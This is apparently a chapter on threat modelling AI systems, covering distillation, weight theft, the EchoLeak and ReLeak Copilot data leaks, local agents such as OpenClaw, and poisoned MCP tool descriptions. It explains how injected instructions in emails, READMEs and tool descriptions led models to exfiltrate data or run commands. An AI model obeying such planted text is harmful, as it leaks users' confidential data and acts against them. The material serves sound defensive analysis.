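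It is also unclear whether anyone can stop distillation. Lawfare expects government action to have a limited impact, because a profitable grey market gives paying users in China access to American models and produces the logs that distillers want as a by-product. An outright ban on access would work, but only by shutting out everyone else too.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) is more optimistic. It reports early evidence from October that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) adds that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning. These figures can only cover the distillers Anthropic knows about, so a lab that switched to a route Anthropic doesn't recognise, such as buying transcripts,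 would be counted as a success.

One of the new defences concerns the conversation history, a data store that many diagrams would leave out. Claude reasons before it answers, and this reasoning is particularly valuable for training. Developers who use Claude through its programming interface receive the reasoning in encrypted blocks and send the blocks back with the rest of the conversation at each turn. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it by editing the conversation before a block. The history was on the customer's side of the trust boundary, but the service treated it as unaltered when it came back.

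The interface now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a block have changed. On several models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it, so a banned distiller can't simply continue old transcripts from a new account. Honest developers may also have to change their programs, since many of these shorten or rewrite old messages to save space. Anthropic began with new accounts, where it saw the most abuse, and applied the rule to every account on its Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models.

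### Stealing the file

Someone who steals the weights gets the exact model and can run it privately for as long as they like. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out how to prevent this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the American research institute RAND. They identify 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* begins its summary of these categories with running unauthorised code, for example through an unpatched software flaw, and misusing existing credentials. Other categories include physical access to the machines, attacks through suppliers, and pressure on staff, such as bribery or extortion.

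According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report also estimates how feasible each vector is for different kinds of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. Its five security levels correspond to five kinds of attacker.

| Security level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
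| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

For each level, the report proposes a benchmark set of controls. A firm decides whom it needs to withstand and compares its own controls with the benchmark. This avoids guessing the probability of a theft, for which there is little public evidence. In Huwyler's sample of 133 AI incidents from 2025, three of the nine threat categories account for 124, leaving at most nine for the other six, including intellectual property. This low count is hard to interpret because a firm may never learn that someone copied a file, or may not disclose it.

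The list of vectors also shows that an ordinary data flow diagram leaves out most of this threat. The bank's diagram includes the model store and the scoring process. It omits the administrators who can log in to both, the backup copies, the building and the company that supplied the servers, any of which could give an attacker a way to the weights.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, later extended the method to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories and defines another five levels. Insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread over source code, documents and people's memories. For the same reason, a system diagram can't show them as part of a single component. An outsider could pick some of them up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.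 RAND still considers the problem manageable and thinks many leading developers may already meet the requirements of the lower levels.

### Controls for each route

| Control | Route | What it hinders | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Answers | Copying that needs many answers through one account | Attacks that need few answers, or that use many accounts |
| Less detailed answers | Answers | Solving for parameters, and collecting the model's reasoning | Training on the answers themselves |
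| Account checks | Answers | Fraudulent accounts | Transcripts bought from real users |
| Comparison across accounts | Answers | Coordinated campaigns | Campaigns that vary their prompts and behaviour enough |
| Encryption | Storage | Reading a stolen disk or an intercepted copy | An intruder on the server, which usually decrypts the weights to use them |
| Isolation | Storage | Intruders who get in through the firm's other systems | Staff who have legitimate access |
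| Limits on outgoing data | Storage | Quick removal of a large file | Small models, or a slow leak that nobody notices |

The right settings depend on the model. Rate limits do little to protect a simple fraud model, because a limit low enough to prevent 41 queries would also block most customers. Withholding the score matters more. Against a language model, an attacker needs millions of answers but can spread the queries over thousands of accounts. The deterministic framework counts rate limits as a core defence against extraction, but an ordinary limit on each account does not deserve full marks in either case.

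The American agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training. They note that the accused firms already check the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures. Altered answers would also harm any honest customer the provider suspected by mistake.

Limits on outgoing data protect weights best when the model is very large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If its servers can send out no more than one megabyte per second, an intruder using the entire allowance would need more than eleven days to copy the file out, which gives the firm time to notice. The same limit allows about 250 answers per second at 4 kilobytes each, or roughly a thousand tokens. At that size, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February total only 64 gigabytes, and they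 would leave as ordinary answers, which the limit has to allow. The parameters of a fraud model with a hundred inputs would fit in a short email, so no practical limit would delay a thief.

Controls against one of these attacks don't stop the other. An attacker who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, without rate limits, account checks or classifiers that flag suspicious patterns. Encrypting the weights doesn't stop an attacker from distilling the model through queries, because the provider decrypts the weights to compute the answers. The analyst should therefore record extraction and weight theft as two threats to the same asset, each with its own score.

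## An email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the firm Aim Security, found that an outsider with no account could get a company's confidential data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. For each question, it searches these sources for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context, the text the model uses to generate its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

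*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of the attack. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions disguised as ordinary business text. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email together with confidential material. The model follows the instructions and puts some of that material into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, and the image request carries the data to the attacker's server. The attack is "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.

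### The path across the diagram

| Crossing | Trust boundary | Control meant to hold there | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside sender to mailbox | Internet to company | Spam and malware filters | The email contained only harmless-looking text |
| Mailbox to retrieval index | Easy to overlook, since both hold the employee's data | None | Outside mail became searchable alongside internal files |
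| Retrieval index to model context | Outsiders' text to text the model may act on | A classifier that looks for prompt injection | It missed the instructions |
| Model context to generated answer | Confidential data to text that an outsider has influenced | None | The model put the data into an image address |
| Generated answer to browser | Copilot's service to the employee's device | A filter that removes outside links and images | It missed a less common way of writing them |
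| Browser to a Microsoft Teams service | Employee's device to permitted websites | The page's list of permitted image sources | Teams was on the list |
| Teams service to attacker's server | Microsoft to the internet | None that stopped the request | The service fetched an outside address on request |

The email first had to reach the model's context. Retrieval systems often represent each passage as a point in a space where passages with similar meanings are close together, and select those nearest to the question. A short email would be near only a few questions, so Aim Labs wrote a long one with sections on many workplace topics, and Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. Microsoft doesn't publish how Copilot's retrieval works, so the index in the diagram is partly a guess.

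The classifier failed because the instructions read like a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Ravia adds that such classifiers are hard to train because good collections of real prompt injections are scarce. Copilot would normally have cited the email as a source, but the email's text also led it to leave out the citation. Reddy and Gujral (2025), who reconstructed the attack from public information in *EchoLeak*, write that the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

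The Teams service needs its own circle in the diagram because it can send requests to the internet. An analyst could easily miss this by ending the diagram at the browser or treating the browser's request to Teams as internal traffic.

Elevation of privilege describes the attack better than information disclosure. An analyst using STRIDE would list information disclosure for the flow from Copilot to the browser, but the employee has permission to read everything in the answer. Ravia compares the attack to a program with few permissions using a more powerful one to open files. Here, the outside sender uses Copilot to reach company files that the sender can't read.

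### Instructions and data in one context

Copilot's context contains Microsoft's instructions, the employee's question, earlier messages, internal documents and outside emails. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, and no component inside it separates the text it should follow as instructions from the text it should only process as data.

Conventional software can keep instructions separate from data. For example, a programmer can send a database a command and a customer's name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command. The official record classifies EchoLeak as an injection flaw, a failure to neutralise special elements in text before passing it on. But ordinary language has no special elements to neutralise. "Please send the figures by Friday" could be an instruction from the employee or part of an email that the employee wants summarised.

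A trust boundary around the model therefore shows what enters and leaves, but not which input influenced which part of the answer. To show that, the boundary would have to divide a single piece of text.

Developers can wrap outside text in markers and instruct the model not to obey anything between them. This can make an attack less likely to succeed, but the model reads the markers as more text and may still follow what is inside them. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate the technique when they present it as a way to enforce a hard separation, and an analyst should not draw the markers as a trust boundary.

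Ravia calls the failure an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions in untrusted input make a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. The term is more specific than "prompt injection". The suggested warning sign is an email that refers to information beyond itself, but legitimate emails do this too, as when a colleague asks for last month's sales figures. A detector built on this sign would either raise many false alarms or miss some attacks. Aim Security had a commercial interest in the idea because it had developed a product to detect such violations.

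### Where the analyst can break the path

The programmer Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a commentary with the same title as Ravia's account. The three elements are access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. An analyst who can't rely on the model to ignore malicious text can treat its output as untrusted, restrict which data it reads together, or block the ways it could send data out.

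Distrusting the output means treating an answer as no more trusted than the least trusted text in the context. If *T* is the level of trust and Copilot retrieves *k* passages, then

*T*(answer) = min(*T*(instructions), *T*(question), *T*(passage 1), …, *T*(passage *k*))

If Copilot's input included even one outside email, the whole answer would be as untrusted as if the email's sender had written it. Copilot could still display the answer as plain text, but the browser could not load images or open links from it without the employee's approval. This would have stopped EchoLeak at the point where the answer passed to the browser.

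The rule would remove links and images from many answers. If one passage in ten came from outside and Copilot retrieved ten passages independently for each answer, about 65% of answers (1 − 0.9¹⁰) would contain outside text. The rule also wouldn't stop an attacker from misleading the employee, for example by getting the model to give a false account number for a payment.

Reddy and Gujral suggest sorting sources by how much the company trusts them and letting Copilot use sources from only one level for each answer. Copilot would use internal sources by default and outside ones only when the employee asks for them. This would have broken the path between the retrieval index and the context, because Copilot would not have read the attacker's email together with the confidential files.

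This option removes some of Copilot's most useful functions. For example, a salesperson could no longer use it to check a customer's request against the company's price list, because Copilot needs both in the same context. It also leaves confidential mail from outside the company exposed. A client's private letter and the attacker's email would both count as outside sources, so Copilot could still retrieve them together.

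Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot were designed never to use mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. Yet in their table of defences, they list a similar rule as failing to stop the final leak. The first claim is more convincing for EchoLeak itself. They ran no tests, so neither claim has experimental support.

Microsoft already partly blocked outgoing flows with a list of permitted image sources. The list had more than two dozen entries, several of which covered every address under a Microsoft domain. Aim Labs found two permitted services, one in SharePoint and one in Teams, that would forward a request to an outside server. The SharePoint service worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but the Teams service had no such condition.

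A stricter block would allow images only from the few addresses Copilot needs and stop the services at those addresses from contacting servers named in a request. Either measure would have broken the attack path near its end. Employees would lose outside images and some link previews, but this matters little for an assistant that mostly produces text. Blocking is therefore the least disruptive option, but the analyst has to find every route by which data could leave.

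### The fix and the severity rating

Microsoft made initial repairs in April 2025 and completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything. Aim Labs and Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Ravia believes that no setting available to customers' administrators could have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft also began removing embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. They add that its patches reportedly included options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some cases.

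Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, while the US National Vulnerability Database lists a score of 7.5, or "high". The entry in GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, shows why they differ. Both scores assume an easy attack over a network that needs no account or user action and exposes a lot of confidential data, but only Microsoft's score assumes that the flaw also affects resources under a different security authority from the vulnerable component.

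Changing only that answer would raise the lower score from 7.5 to 8.6. The rest of the difference comes from a small effect on data integrity, which only Microsoft counted. The two organisations therefore disagreed mainly about whether the attack had crossed a trust boundary.

SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, and Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Outsiders can't check this, but Microsoft was well placed to know, since the data would have passed through its Teams service. EchoLeak is more accurately called a demonstration on a live product, though Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of someone "weaponising" prompt injection to take data from a production system.

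### Later leaks of the same shape

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar earlier flaw in Copilot. An email led the assistant to hide inbox data in a link, but the employee had to click the link for the data to leak. Since EchoLeak, researchers have found several other ways to get malicious instructions in and data out.

| Flaw | Fixed | Way in | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Copilot flaw | July 2024 | Email | A link that the employee clicks |
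| EchoLeak | May 2025 | Email | An image that the browser loads through Teams |
| ShadowLeak | August 2025 | Email in a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT | A web request from the provider's servers |
| SearchLeak | By June 2026 | A link that the employee clicks | A request through Microsoft's search engine, Bing |
| ReLeak (three flaws) | September to November 2026 | Email | An image loaded through Bing, a link in a saved file, or code that Copilot runs |

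In ShadowLeak, ChatGPT's Deep Research tool read the malicious email and then visited the attacker's web address itself, so a list of permitted sites in the user's browser would not have helped. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request might never appear in the user's browser or in the company's monitoring of its own devices.

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a one-click attack of the same name, found by the security firm Varonis. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so the usual advice to check where a link goes would have been little use. The severity scores again differed. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*, Microsoft rated the flaw 6.5 because the victim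 had to click, while the rating in the US database was 7.5 because it was scored as needing no user action.

TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Varonis found another Copilot flaw, CoSnitch, which combined malicious links with false entries in the assistant's persistent memory. Memory that lasts between conversations is another data store, so the analyst should ask who can write to it.

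ReLeak is the closest match to EchoLeak. The same research team, now at Cato Networks, disclosed it on 3 December 2026 in Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*. In all three attacks, Copilot retrieved an unread email while answering an ordinary question, and Microsoft's defences against prompt injection failed to block it. The data then left in different ways:

- **Images.** Microsoft restricted which sites the browser could load images from, but Bing made a separate request to the attacker's server. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that the browser triggered this automatically when it loaded the image. Bing was already on the list of permitted sites that Aim Labs published in 2025.
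- **Saved files.** Copilot put a link containing confidential data into a document and saved it to the company's storage. A background process, probably an automatic link check, contacted the address one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, as Tamilselvan (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft*, describes. Nobody had to open the file.
- **Code.** Copilot can run short programs in an isolated environment, which Microsoft's documentation said had no access to outside networks. The researchers' code still reached an external server, because the restriction depended on settings that the code could change.

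*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft rated the code flaw 8.6. Microsoft fixed all three flaws on its own servers, and Cato knows of no affected customers. Cato complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, but the evidence supports its complaint, since an email could still direct Copilot more than a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak.

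The saved-file attack also shows that labelling Copilot's answer as untrusted is not enough if Copilot can copy the answer into a document that other software trusts. The label has to stay with the text in every file it is copied to, and every process that reads those files has to treat the labelled text as untrusted.

Keeping outside mail away from confidential files would have stopped all three attacks at the same point, whereas blocking the exits required a separate fix for each. A firm could keep its most sensitive files out of any context that contains outside mail and rely on blocked exits to protect the rest. This would preserve most of Copilot's usefulness, and the protection of the most sensitive files would not depend on finding every exit.

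### Microsoft's 2026 guidance

Microsoft's 2019 guidance told reviewers to assume that an attacker had compromised the training data. Its 2026 guidance recommends similar suspicion of what a model reads while in use. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* warns that "data and control paths blur" when a model can interpret ordinary language as an instruction. EchoLeak fits this description because the email was handled as data but ended up controlling the answer.

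In the same guidance, Microsoft says that failures often occur at integration boundaries, where components meet, rather than within single components. The evidence for this is more mixed. In EchoLeak, the list of permitted sites and the Teams service each worked as Microsoft had designed them, and data leaked only because of how they worked together. But the classifier and the link filter failed at their own tasks, which testers could have discovered by examining each separately. The same is true of the isolated environment in ReLeak. Microsoft gives no count of incidents to support its claim, so analysts should check both the components and the connections between them.

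The most useful advice concerns the software that assembles the prompt, which Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* calls a "first-class security boundary". On the diagram, it would be a process between the retrieval index and the model. It is the last point where ordinary software can still identify the source of each passage, so any rule about what Copilot may read together has to apply there or earlier. The software also has to record the least trusted source so that later components can treat the answer accordingly.

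Microsoft also advises against ranking threats by multiplying impact by likelihood, because in a very large service something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It instead sets priorities by impact and uses likelihood to choose the response, such as human review for rare failures and automatic controls for frequent ones. This calculation of frequency applies better to accidents than to attacks. An attacker who finds an email that works can send it as often as they like, which is another reason not to dismiss a severe attack as unlikely.

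In its guidance, Microsoft accepts that models will sometimes misunderstand what people intend, and aims to limit the damage. It recommends separating instructions from outside text, restricting outgoing requests and requiring approval for risky actions, but acknowledges that these controls add complexity, delay and work for staff. It says teams should rethink any feature they can't defend without unacceptable harm. Automatic image loading seems a good candidate, yet Copilot's answers still triggered it when Cato tested them in 2026.

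## Agents that run tools on a user's computer

Local agents are designed so that other software acts on the text the model writes, the same mechanism through which Copilot leaked data. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine, can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages when the user asks in ordinary language. An attacker who gets instructions into such an agent may be able to do the same things with the user's permissions.

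### From text to action

The language model in an agent only produces text. The program around it, called the runtime, assembles the model's input and carries out the actions specified in the model's output.

| Part | What it does | What an attacker could gain there |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt builder | Assembles the model's context from instructions, requests, files and earlier results | A way to give the model instructions |
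| Model | Writes an answer or a request to use a tool | Influence over which tools run |
| Tool dispatcher | Matches the request to a function and runs it | Commands on the computer |
| Skill or plug-in loader | Installs and starts extra tools, often from strangers | Code inside the agent |
| Memory | Keeps notes between conversations | Instructions that return in later conversations |
| Credentials | Give access to email, cloud services and other accounts | Those accounts |
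| Operating system | Controls files, programs and the network | The whole machine |

The tool dispatcher carries out the requests that the model writes. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of attacks on agents by Dehghantanha and Homayoun, shows how this can go wrong. A user asks a coding agent to find a popular project online and set it up. The agent downloads one and reads its README, the file of installation instructions, where an attacker has added a line telling any AI to download and run a certain program. The prompt builder puts the README into the context, and the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data, writes a request to run the download command.

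The model's request can harm the computer only when the dispatcher passes the command to the operating system, which treats it like any other command from the machine's owner. If the diagram shows the agent as one circle, there is nowhere to place a check between the request and the command. The diagram needs separate circles for the model and the dispatcher, with a trust boundary between them.

### An audit of OpenClaw's source code

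In June 2026, researchers published an audit of the OpenClaw code that runs tools on a user's computer. They started from STRIDE and asked where in the runtime each kind of threat would occur. They identified five boundaries where data that an attacker may control reaches a privileged operation. At each boundary, a particular component is responsible for checking the data.

| Boundary | STRIDE threat | What crosses | Privileged operation | Component responsible |
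|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the prompt | Tampering | Untrusted text | The model treats the text as a trusted instruction | Prompt builder, memory writer |
| Into a tool | Tampering | Arguments that the model or user controls | Running a command or loading code | Tool dispatcher, skill loader |
| Into the computer | Elevation of privilege | A file path or a setting for the sandbox (an isolated environment) | Access to files and other resources | File adapter, sandbox manager |
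| Out to networks and logs | Information disclosure | A web address, log message or error | Sending a request or writing a log | Network client, logger |
| Into the agent's own functions | Spoofing | The caller's claimed identity | Whatever the function is allowed to do | Permission gate |

Tampering appears twice because a check at one of these boundaries doesn't protect the other. Removing hidden control characters from a file before the model reads it won't stop the model from writing a dangerous command later, and checking commands won't keep false instructions out of the agent's memory.

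The researchers left out repudiation because it concerns the integrity of logs rather than the coding weaknesses they were looking for. They also left out most denial of service, except for cases visible in the code, such as a missing limit on input size. Both choices make sense for a code audit, but a full threat model of an agent should include repudiation. If an agent deletes a folder, the user will need a good log to find out whether their own request, the model or a line in a README was responsible.

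The audit covered one project, OpenClaw, which published 602 security advisories, or notices of flaws, between 31 January and 15 May 2026. The researchers could recover usable code from before the fix for 446 advisories, including 12 of critical severity and 134 of high severity. The most common type, with 77 cases, was authorisation bypass, where the runtime lets someone do something they don't have permission to do.

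Many of these flaws would exist even if the model refused every malicious instruction. In one, OpenClaw wrote a Telegram web address containing a secret into an error message.

The researchers used the 229 older advisories to write new rules for two code-scanning programs, Semgrep and CodeQL, and tested the rules on the 217 newer ones. Semgrep detected 21.7% of the newer flaws with its standard rules and 66.8% with the new ones. CodeQL's detection rate rose from 13.8% to 75.1%. The standard rules mostly look for mistakes typical of websites, whereas the new ones look for things that agents do. One new rule finds code that copies the name of the working folder into the model's instructions without cleaning it. A folder's name can contain line breaks, so whoever names the folder can add their own instructions.

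These detection rates are generous because the researchers counted a flaw as detected if the scanner flagged anything in a file that the fix later changed, even for an unrelated reason. The rules also did badly on flaws where something was missing from the code. For example, a list of forbidden commands that lacks an entry looks the same as a correct one, so a scanner can't find the flaw unless it knows what the list should contain.

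The two scanning programs gave 3,473 and 3,756 warnings for the version of OpenClaw current in early June. One reviewer checked 50 of these and judged six correct, meaning only that the code matched the pattern in the rule. The reviewer did not show that anyone could exploit the flagged code. The audit is therefore good evidence of where OpenClaw's known flaws were, but weak evidence of how many remain.

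Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 OpenClaw advisories differently, by the part of the architecture where each flaw occurred and the kind of trust it violated. The parts, which include command policy, the sandbox and plug-ins, fit the five boundaries fairly well. But both groups studied the same project, so their agreement can't show that other agents are weak in the same places.

### Flaws that someone has triggered

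In *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 44 vulnerabilities in five popular coding agents (Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code) and triggered every one while the agent was running. Twelve now have official vulnerability identifiers.

Their method starts with a graph of the agent's components and the calls and data flows between them. They mark known or suspected weaknesses and existing defences on the graph, then trace paths from places where outsiders can supply input to dangerous operations such as running a command. For each path, they write an attack, build a realistic conversation that should lead the agent to the weak point, and check whether harm occurs. They tried an average of 14 paths per agent, and about 63% led to a confirmed vulnerability.

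The conversation is needed because a weakness in the code may not be exploitable. The model may never call the dangerous function during that kind of task, or another check may block the call. In Langflow, a sixth product, Lv and colleagues confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, while a tool that only reads code confirmed none.

In Aider, one model plans a change and passes the plan to another model, which edits the code. A setting turns off the check that the plan would otherwise go through before it reaches the second model. A diagram that shows both models as one "AI" component would omit this flow.

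The testers had the source code and full control of the test environment. Their results show that the flaws are real, but not how easily an outsider would find them.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A tool's developer runs a server, which sends the agent each tool's name, description and parameters. A client inside the user's application (the host) passes these to the model so that it can choose a tool. Text written by an outside developer therefore enters the model's context before the user makes a request.

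Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, divided a system in which an agent runs tools on a user's computer into five components and used STRIDE to list 57 threats.

| Component | Threats | Rated critical | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host and client | 10 | 0 | A hidden configuration file connects the agent to an attacker's server when a developer opens a project |
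| Model | 13 | 1 | Prompt injection, poisoned training data, model theft |
| MCP server | 19 | 6 | Injected commands, a trusted tool that turns malicious after an update |
| External data stores and tools | 10 | 1 | Malicious tool descriptions, access to files outside the permitted folder |
| Authorisation server | 5 | 0 | Stolen access tokens, guessed passwords |

Tampering accounts for 22 of the threats and information disclosure for 16. Repudiation appears once, as poor logging on the server.

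The severity ratings use DREAD and have the weaknesses Shostack criticised. Exposure of configuration files that hold keys and access tokens scores 10 out of 50, with zero for damage. Yet in one of Huang and colleagues' tests, the attack steals such a file, and they describe the result as a possible full compromise of the user's credentials. They acknowledge that the scores are subjective.

They also conclude that the most severe weaknesses are on the client side, although they rated none of the ten host and client threats critical. This is because they count the client's most serious problem, tool poisoning, under data stores and tools. In tool poisoning, a malicious tool description comes from the server, but the attack works because the client passes the description to the model unchecked. A reader who looked only at the client's list would miss this threat.

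In November 2025, researchers tested seven clients against four poisoned tools. One was presented as a tool for adding two numbers, but its description included instructions for the model to read secret files first and pass their contents along as a "sidenote". Another was described as having priority over all other tools, so that it could record what the user did. The other two were meant to produce a misleading link and to make the agent download and run a script.

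| Client | Model | Attacks stopped | Partly successful | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | Several, by default setting | 0 | 0 | 4 |

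The results of Huang and colleagues don't establish their claim that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. The three clients that used only Claude Sonnet 4.5 had identical totals, though they did not fail on the same attack, and Cursor, which did worst, used other models. In the file-reading test, Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue were safe because the model refused to read the files. Claude Code and Gemini CLI stopped the misleading link only because they run in a text terminal, where Huang and colleagues say no link can appear.

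The products have changed since 2025, so the table is a poor guide to which one to use now. The more lasting finding is that five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions and relied largely on the model to refuse. Attackers can target that refusal by writing more persuasive descriptions, so an analyst should record it as helpful but not draw it as a trust boundary.

### A small trusted core

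In traditional security terms, *SoK* calls the model an "untrusted code generator". The runtime should check the model's output before running it, as it would code from an unknown source. This check must happen in the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise would undermine the security of the whole system. A smaller and simpler base is easier to inspect, and ideally to prove correct.

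Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the model untrusted, yet they include its weights and standing instructions in the trusted base. This is hard to reconcile, because a system that is secure only while its model behaves well trusts the model. For future research, they suggest a more consistent design in which the model only proposes actions and a small program with fixed rules decides which may run.

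*L3M* (2026) describes a runtime whose designers assume that an attacker's text has already succeeded and that the model will do whatever the text says. Text in a project file can lead the model to try to publish code, but the attempt fails unless the user's written grant allows it. The designers trust only the user and a short list of software, which includes six small files of their own, a proof checker, the Linux kernel and the model provider's interface. The trusted code is still large, because the Linux kernel alone has millions of lines. The designers also concede that the runtime can't control what the model writes to the user or what the user pastes elsewhere.

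A permission can also be too broad. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes another such runtime, warns that an attacker may get the model to combine actions that look reasonable separately but are dangerous together. For example, reading a customer list and sending an email are both normal for an office assistant, but together they could leak the list. *Agent libOS* does not claim that the runtime stops a permitted recipient from passing data on.

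Keeping the trusted base small is difficult in practice. In *AgentKernel* (2026), it is large and includes two classifiers that are language models. The designers ask whether they could replace one of them with fixed rules. They should if they can, because text that fools the agent's model might also fool a classifier. Their guarantees also require that the agent has no other route to its tools and storage. On a personal computer it often has one, through saved passwords and open folders that were there before anyone installed the agent.

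*SoK* proposes a way to measure how well a design separates untrusted text from dangerous actions. Let *U* be the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions on a diagram of the system. The privilege-escalation distance is the length of the shortest path between them:

PED = min dist(*u*, π), over all *u* in *U* and π in Π

In the coding agent, the path runs from the README to the prompt builder, the model, the dispatcher and the operating system's command line, so the distance is 4. *SoK* treats a higher number as safer, but the distance includes steps that check nothing. If a developer added another model that passed every request on unchanged, the distance would rise to 5 and the attack would still work. Counting the checks that an attacker's wording can't defeat would be more informative.

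### Layers in place of a core

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, promotes a broader scheme called MAESTRO. Ken Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced it because he thought STRIDE overlooked threats such as poisoned training data, agents whose goals drift from their owners', and agents that collude. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each:

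1. Foundation models (someone copies the model)
2. Data operations (someone poisons documents that the agent looks up)
3. Agent frameworks (a software library contains malicious code)
4. Deployment and infrastructure (an attacker takes over the machine that runs the agent)
5. Evaluation and observability (false monitoring data hide an attack)
6. Security and compliance (an attacker evades an AI that looks for intrusions)
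7. Agent ecosystem (fake reviews promote a malicious agent)

MAESTRO is most useful for threats outside the runtime. An analyst working from OpenClaw's five boundaries would be unlikely to think of fake reviews, and a trusted core gives the analyst no way to tell whether someone poisoned the model before the user installed it. MAESTRO also has separate layers for monitoring and security tools, which remind the analyst that an attacker can target these defences.

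The layers are much less useful for tracing how an attack moves. Most of the five boundaries in the OpenClaw audit fall within the agent-framework layer, where MAESTRO has general entries such as "input validation attacks". That entry doesn't specify that the dispatcher has to check a command's arguments. The path from the README to the command line crosses several layers, and a separate list for each layer doesn't show how the steps connect. A trusted core has the opposite strengths, since it shows exactly where the system can stop an action but little about why the model requested it.

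It can also be unclear which layer a threat belongs to. *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, applies MAESTRO to an agent that books business flights. It classes excessive agent permissions as a security and compliance problem, and later classes the same kind of problem as an infrastructure issue. This does no harm if the team finds the threat either way, but if two teams divided the work by layer, each might leave the threat to the other.

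The Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* for public review in June 2026. It has ten layers in three domains, and some of the layers cut across the others to enforce a central "Trust Control Plane" for governance, safety, monitoring and identity. This brings MAESTRO closer to having a trusted core, although a control plane with so many duties is unlikely to be small.

It is unclear how many firms use any of these schemes. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) call the original version of MAESTRO a "conceptual map" and complain that developers are putting agents into production without threat models.

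### An agent without a fixed role

Bishop Fox objects to STRIDE's method of assigning threats by element type, because an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an outside party at once. An agent may also be a trusted insider for one part of the system and a potential attacker for another.

Its flight-booking example shows when this matters. In the simplest version, the agent only retrieves approved airlines and travel profiles from a company database. STRIDE works well here because the threats would be almost the same if an ordinary program replaced the agent. In a later version, the agent also interacts with airlines' systems and the company's approval process. An airline's reply could contain instructions to skip approval, or list part of the price as fees so that an expensive flight looks cheapest. The agent now passes on the airline's text and also uses the approval system.

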